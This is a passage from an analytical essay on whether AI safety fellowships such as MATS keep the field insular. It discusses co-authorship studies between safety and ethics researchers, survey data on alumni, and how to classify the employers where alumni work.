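Despite this funding, some alumni do deal with outsiders. Tarbell's fellows work in newsrooms. Epoch AI has done paid work for the EU AI Office, a British ministry, a hedge fund and several AI companies. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, yet it published one of the most critical articles about the community's insularity.

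### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides the best quantitative evidence on collaboration. It examines how often AI safety researchers collaborate with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased hiring software. Much of AI ethics research concerns fairness, accountability and privacy.

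They began with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Papers with only safety terms counted as safety, those with only ethics terms counted as ethics, and 9.5% were mixed. They labeled authors the same way and drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

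In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between two authors from the same group. The two groups are of similar size, so one would expect about half if people chose co-authors without regard to subject. The separation is therefore real, but the 83.1% figure probably exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations stayed within their own group. The three percentages are exactly consistent with a calculation that has only two groups, yet 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. The calculation must either leave out the mixed authors or assign each of them to one side, and they are the people most likely to connect the two subjects.

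To see who connects the groups, Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% were still on 52.9%, so a few prolific authors would connect much of this network even without a divide between the subjects.

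The distances between authors also suggest a moderate divide. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The share was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. An ethics author was therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety author than of another ethics author.

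These findings don't show how isolated alumni are, because Roytburg and Miller did not identify graduates of MATS or any other program. Their safety terms include "AI robustness" and "explainability", which many computer scientists study without any link to the AI safety community. The study therefore counts as safety authors some of the outsiders whose contact with alumni is in question. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where alumni publish much of their work.

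A direct test would match the names of fellows and mentors to this network and count how many of an alumnus's co-authors had never been either. The result would also depend on how the field is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that counts any project aiming to reduce harm from AI as AI safety. By that definition, ethics researchers already belong to the same field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety researchers and organizations often talk about their field in ways that conflict with this definition.

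### How the community develops its ideas

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's ideas in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *First Monday* in 2024. An epistemic culture is how a group of experts habitually decides which questions matter and what counts as a good answer. They traced how effective altruism, the study of existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. They then examined four ways the resulting group develops and passes on its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

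Fellowships combine several of these. A mentor teaches a newcomer which problems matter, and the newcomer may then post results on a forum where the mentor's colleagues comment on them. If this process shapes people strongly, placing alumni in many sectors doesn't necessarily end the isolation. An alumnus who advises a ministry may bring the community's assumptions to an office where few people can question them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which draws on the study, says this culture drives much of today's AI research and policymaking.

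The study's main limitation here is that it deliberately focuses on one community, so it can describe how people in AI safety come to agree, but not whether they are more inward-looking than other researchers. Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest that the difference is small for AI ethics, at least, since 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations also stayed within their group.

According to Transformer's article, some researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and "reinvent" existing methods. Interpretability has been one of the most popular subjects at MATS, so this criticism probably applies to some fellows.

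Another example concerns scheming, Apollo's specialty. The article quotes researchers who compared this work to studies of ape language about 50 years ago, when researchers hoping to find language were too ready to see it. These critics took the risk of scheming seriously, but noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers claiming to find it, and that these authors belonged to a close community that already expected it.

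Researchers in the community mostly defend their habits on practical grounds. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is slow compared with frontier AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, said it was much easier to take someone familiar than to vet a stranger. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalled that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Early alignment researchers could hardly have found many academic collaborators at that time.

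Speed is a good reason to publish a result online first, but it doesn't explain why someone would never submit it to a conference afterwards. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons he had heard from researchers outside academia. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. The first reason amounts to isolation. Mentors could help with the second, and the conference papers that many MATS alumni have written suggest that some already do.

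Disagreement about priorities also keeps the groups apart. Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint from the ethics side that speculation about future catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. People on the safety side complain that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to implement. Meeting more often might help researchers understand these objections, but it wouldn't make them agree on which harms are most urgent.

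### Do the programs narrow the field or open it?

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 63% of respondents said they had met a research collaborator, 54% had met a mentor or adviser, and 15% had made none of the connections MATS asked about. Many of these contacts were probably other fellows, mentors or people at networking events for Bay Area safety researchers. MATS did not report how many of them worked outside the community.

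One alum said the program had made them feel much more "in the alignment world". They knew more people and opportunities, and expected this to influence major life decisions. Another called the program slightly negative, saying it had reduced their interest in the field and made them feel they had no place in the community, though they wondered whether realizing this might be for the better. Because of response bias, negative experiences like this may be more common than the survey suggests.

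The strongest argument that the programs narrow the field starts with how fellows learn. One respondent thought the most valuable part of MATS was quickly absorbing the "world-models" of experienced alignment researchers. This is an efficient way to learn, but it also passes on the researchers' mistakes. MATS favors applicants whose references come from the field, and alumni later return as mentors or help decide on grants. Even if nobody excludes critics on purpose, someone with a very different view of AI risk may therefore have to persuade people with similar training at every stage.

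The best argument that the programs open the field is that they bring in newcomers. In the LinkedIn dataset of nine fellowships, only 12.4% of people had done another one beforehand, and the dataset's compiler concluded that fellowships usually recruit from outside the standard sequence of programs. MATS has also advertised more widely, sending its summer 2026 invitation to a mailing list for computational linguists, who include some of the researchers most likely to notice when a fellow reinvents an old method. Outside MATS, Kidd now advises a group called Black in AI Safety and Ethics, according to Kidd's forum biography.

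The 12.4% figure may understate how many people had earlier ties to the community. Someone with no earlier fellowship may still have taken an introductory course, belonged to an effective altruism group at university or read LessWrong for years, and LinkedIn profiles may leave out short programs. Still, the figure would be much higher if the community were a closed group that only passed the same people around.

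The two cases are compatible because one is mainly about how people enter the field and the other is about what happens afterward. The programs probably bring in many people whom alignment researchers would otherwise never have met, then teach them a fairly narrow range of subjects and introduce them mostly to one another. In the 2024 survey, 46% of alumni said they would benefit from more connections to research collaborators. Introductions to researchers outside the community would meet that need and reduce the isolation.

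Some outside researchers are also entering the field without a fellowship. Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10 million for an institute where Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The American defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability and on controlling AI, according to Manifund. As more academics enter the field with their own funding, alumni may find it easier to work with them.

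### Which destinations count as inside the network?

The number of alumni who have left the network depends on which employers count as part of it. A strict definition includes only employers linked to the community through their founders and funders. A broad definition also includes teams where alumni work every day with many colleagues from the community.

MATS reported that more than 200 alumni worked at eight employers it named and at other organizations. The table applies both definitions to the eight employers.

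| Employer | Sector | Inside under the strict definition? | Inside under the broad definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Company, formerly a nonprofit | Yes | Yes |
| METR | Nonprofit | Yes, because of its origins | Yes |
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | Disputed | Yes, for safety teams |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier lab | No | Yes, for safety teams |
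| OpenAI | Frontier lab | No | Yes, for safety teams |
| UK AISI | Government | No | Arguably, for alignment teams |
| RAND | Think tank | No | Arguably, for some AI teams |

The eight employers on the list look varied by sector. Three of them are inside the community under the strict definition, or four if Anthropic is included, and all eight are under the broadest definition. MATS has not published how many alumni work at each employer, so these counts are a poor guide to how many alumni work inside the community.

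Of the 56 respondents to the 2024 survey who worked in alignment, 21 were independent researchers, most of whom probably lived on community grants, and 35 had a job or internship. MATS did not say where the 35 worked, so this rough calculation uses an invented split: 12 at community-linked nonprofits, 14 on lab safety teams, 4 at public AI institutes, and 5 at universities or other outside employers.

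| Who counts as inside | People, out of 56 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers and staff of community-linked nonprofits | 33 | 59% |
| The same, plus public institutes | 37 | 66% |
| The same, plus lab safety teams | 47 | 84% |
| The same, plus both | 51 | 91% |

In this example, counting the labs and public institutes as inside the community raises the share inside from 59% to 91%, and the labs account for much more of the increase than the institutes do. The balance could be different for a policy program. Four of the 27 people on ERA's alumni list work at public AI institutes, so reclassifying those institutes alone changes the result by 15 percentage points.

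It seems very likely that more than half of the group was inside the community in 2024, even under the strict definition, at least among those who answered. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the invented split. If all 21 independent researchers lived on community money, only eight of the other 35 needed to work for community-linked employers to make a majority. The conclusion is less certain today, because fewer alumni now seem to live on personal grants and the labs have hired many more safety researchers.

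The evidence on the public institutes is mixed. AISI answers to the British government, and its staff work with officials who have no connection to the community. But it also partners with and supports METR, and some of its alignment researchers left to help start Resolution. Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. AISI staff can move into community-funded jobs without changing their research subject or many of their colleagues.

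The strict definition is better for someone worried about dependence on a few donors, because AISI and Google DeepMind pay their staff with money the community doesn't control. The broad definition suits someone worried about shared blind spots, since taking a government job doesn't change what a person learned from their mentor. Programs could serve both readers by publishing the number of alumni at each employer, counting lab safety teams separately from the rest of the lab.
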